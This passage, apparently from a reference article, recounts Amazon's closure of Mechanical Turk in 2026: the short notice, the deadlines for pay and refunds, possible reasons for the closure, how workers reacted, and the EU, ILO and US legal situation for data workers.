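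The second announcement came on 25 August, less than four weeks after the first change took effect. A banner on the site gave 30 September as the date of permanent closure, and Annie Palmer reported it for CNBC that evening. Amazon e-mailed users two days after the banner appeared. Krystal Kauffman had worked on the platform since 2015 and became an organiser with Turkopticon in 2020. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), she writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner, and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from one another.

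Users therefore had at most 36 days' notice. AWS typically gives customers 12 months, according to *Services in Sunset*, its list of products being discontinued. All 16 entries from 2026 have exactly a year between the announcement and the end of support. Pawloski told CNBC that some of Mechanical Turk's customers in insurance and travel had five weeks to look for another supplier.

Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) set out what would happen to the remaining work and money.

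| Date | What happened or was due |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | Workers could no longer submit HITs, and unfinished ones expired |
| 30 October 2026 | Last day for requesters to approve or reject work and to pay bonuses |
| 30 November 2026 | Workers' deadline for checking their payment settings, and Amazon's deadline for refunding requesters |
| 28 January 2027 | Last day on which users can see their transaction history |

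Amazon kept its usual rule of approving work automatically after 30 days. Requesters could still reject answers during those 30 days, so workers could lose pay even after the platform had closed. The two November deadlines were originally 30 October, and Amazon did not change them until 12 November. Workers who missed the later deadline have to contact customer service.

**Related services.** The same page also caused some confusion by stating that the closure "also applies to" SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's tool for organising labelling projects, and Amazon Augmented AI. Neither product closed, and neither appears among the services that AWS is ending, but on 30 September their customers lost the option of sending tasks to Mechanical Turk. Both products had already stopped taking new customers, on 30 July according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial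 Artificial Intelligence"*, but existing customers can still use them. AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* lists two other sources of labour, a customer's own staff and outside labelling companies.

### Explanations for the closure

Amazon gave almost no reason for the closure, citing only an "assessment" of its programs, tools and services in the banner. The Next Web quotes a spokesperson, Montana MacLachlan, as saying the company remained focused on giving customers the best possible experience. Amazon also didn't disclose how many workers were still active, and the figure of 500,000 in its documentation was the same one it had advertised in 2017.

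Pawloski told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years as Amazon put less into improving it and workers moved to rivals. She describes the company in *In These Times* as "quietly divesting" while Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific took more of the market. The Next Web gives more weight to AI, because Mechanical Turk sold answers to questions that were easy for people and hard for machines, and far fewer such questions remain.

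Both explanations are plausible, but language models alone don't explain the closure, because Prolific's participants could use the same chatbots and Prolific is still in business. Xu and Malkin's survey suggests why a researcher might have left Mechanical Turk for Prolific. They also cite studies, some from before ChatGPT, that found worse data on Mechanical Turk than on its competitors. Language models probably sped up a decline that Amazon had done little to stop, although only Amazon knows what was in its assessment.

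### How the workers responded

Pawloski called the closure "bittersweet, but not unexpected". She had started in 2008, tagging photographs during maternity leave. In 2012, after losing another job, she began working on the platform full-time so that she could care for her son. Dozens of workers contacted her when they heard the news. They remembered favourite tasks as well as bad ones. One of Pawloski's favourites had been finding brick kilns in satellite images to help track child labour. In *‘Losing a piece of my life’*, Schlosser (2026) also found nostalgia and anxiety on workers' forums.

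Kauffman was angrier. She had turned to the platform when illness forced her to work from home, and she rejects the argument that people like her freely chose low pay. In her view, Amazon built a business on cheap labour and then abandoned it with a month's notice. Amazon and its supporters had long said that Mechanical Turk was never meant to be a full-time job. That may have been the company's intention, but by 2026 Amazon had known for years that some people lived on the income, and a year's notice would have given them more time to replace it.

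Turkopticon plans to continue. According to In These Times, it had helped more than 1,000 workers reverse mistaken suspensions, and its database held over half a million reviews of requesters. The reviews lost most of their practical use when the marketplace closed, but the group had already begun to support data workers on other platforms.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the most detailed new rules. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026, two months after Mechanical Turk closed, to put it into national law. The Next Web notes that the directive covers platforms for very small tasks. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A person, not software, must decide whether to suspend a worker's account, and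 the worker must be able to contest the decision. This rule is meant to catch mistakes such as Amazon's suspension of the mother and son who shared an internet address.

The directive covers work done in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it doesn't protect an annotator in Nairobi or Manila. Even within the EU, workers depend on their own country's legislation. If a government missed the December deadline, a worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

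An international treaty could eventually reach further. In June 2025, members of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, decided to prepare a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation on platform work, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them. They normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so one adopted in June 2026 could not be in force anywhere by December.

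The United States has no comprehensive federal law on data work, as Kauffman points out, so workers have mostly relied on the courts. Several suits are in California, where a company that treats someone as a contractor generally has to show, among other things, that the person works free of its control. In December 2024 and January 2025, former workers there sued Scale AI, alleging that it had misclassified them as contractors and underpaid them. A case against Surge AI followed in May 2025, with similar claims about classification and unpaid training. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale's pay practices the same month.

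In another suit against Scale, filed in January 2025, workers allege psychological harm from having to write or review prompts about subjects such as suicide and child abuse without adequate support. Scale said that it gave advance notice of sensitive content, let people opt out and offered wellness programmes. No court has made findings on either side's claims.

Workers may also find it harder to sue a client on another continent. Former Facebook moderators employed by Sama in Nairobi sued both Sama and Meta. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument and allowed the cases to proceed. The ruling made it harder for clients to avoid Kenyan courts by hiring through a supplier, but it did not decide whether Meta had mistreated anyone.
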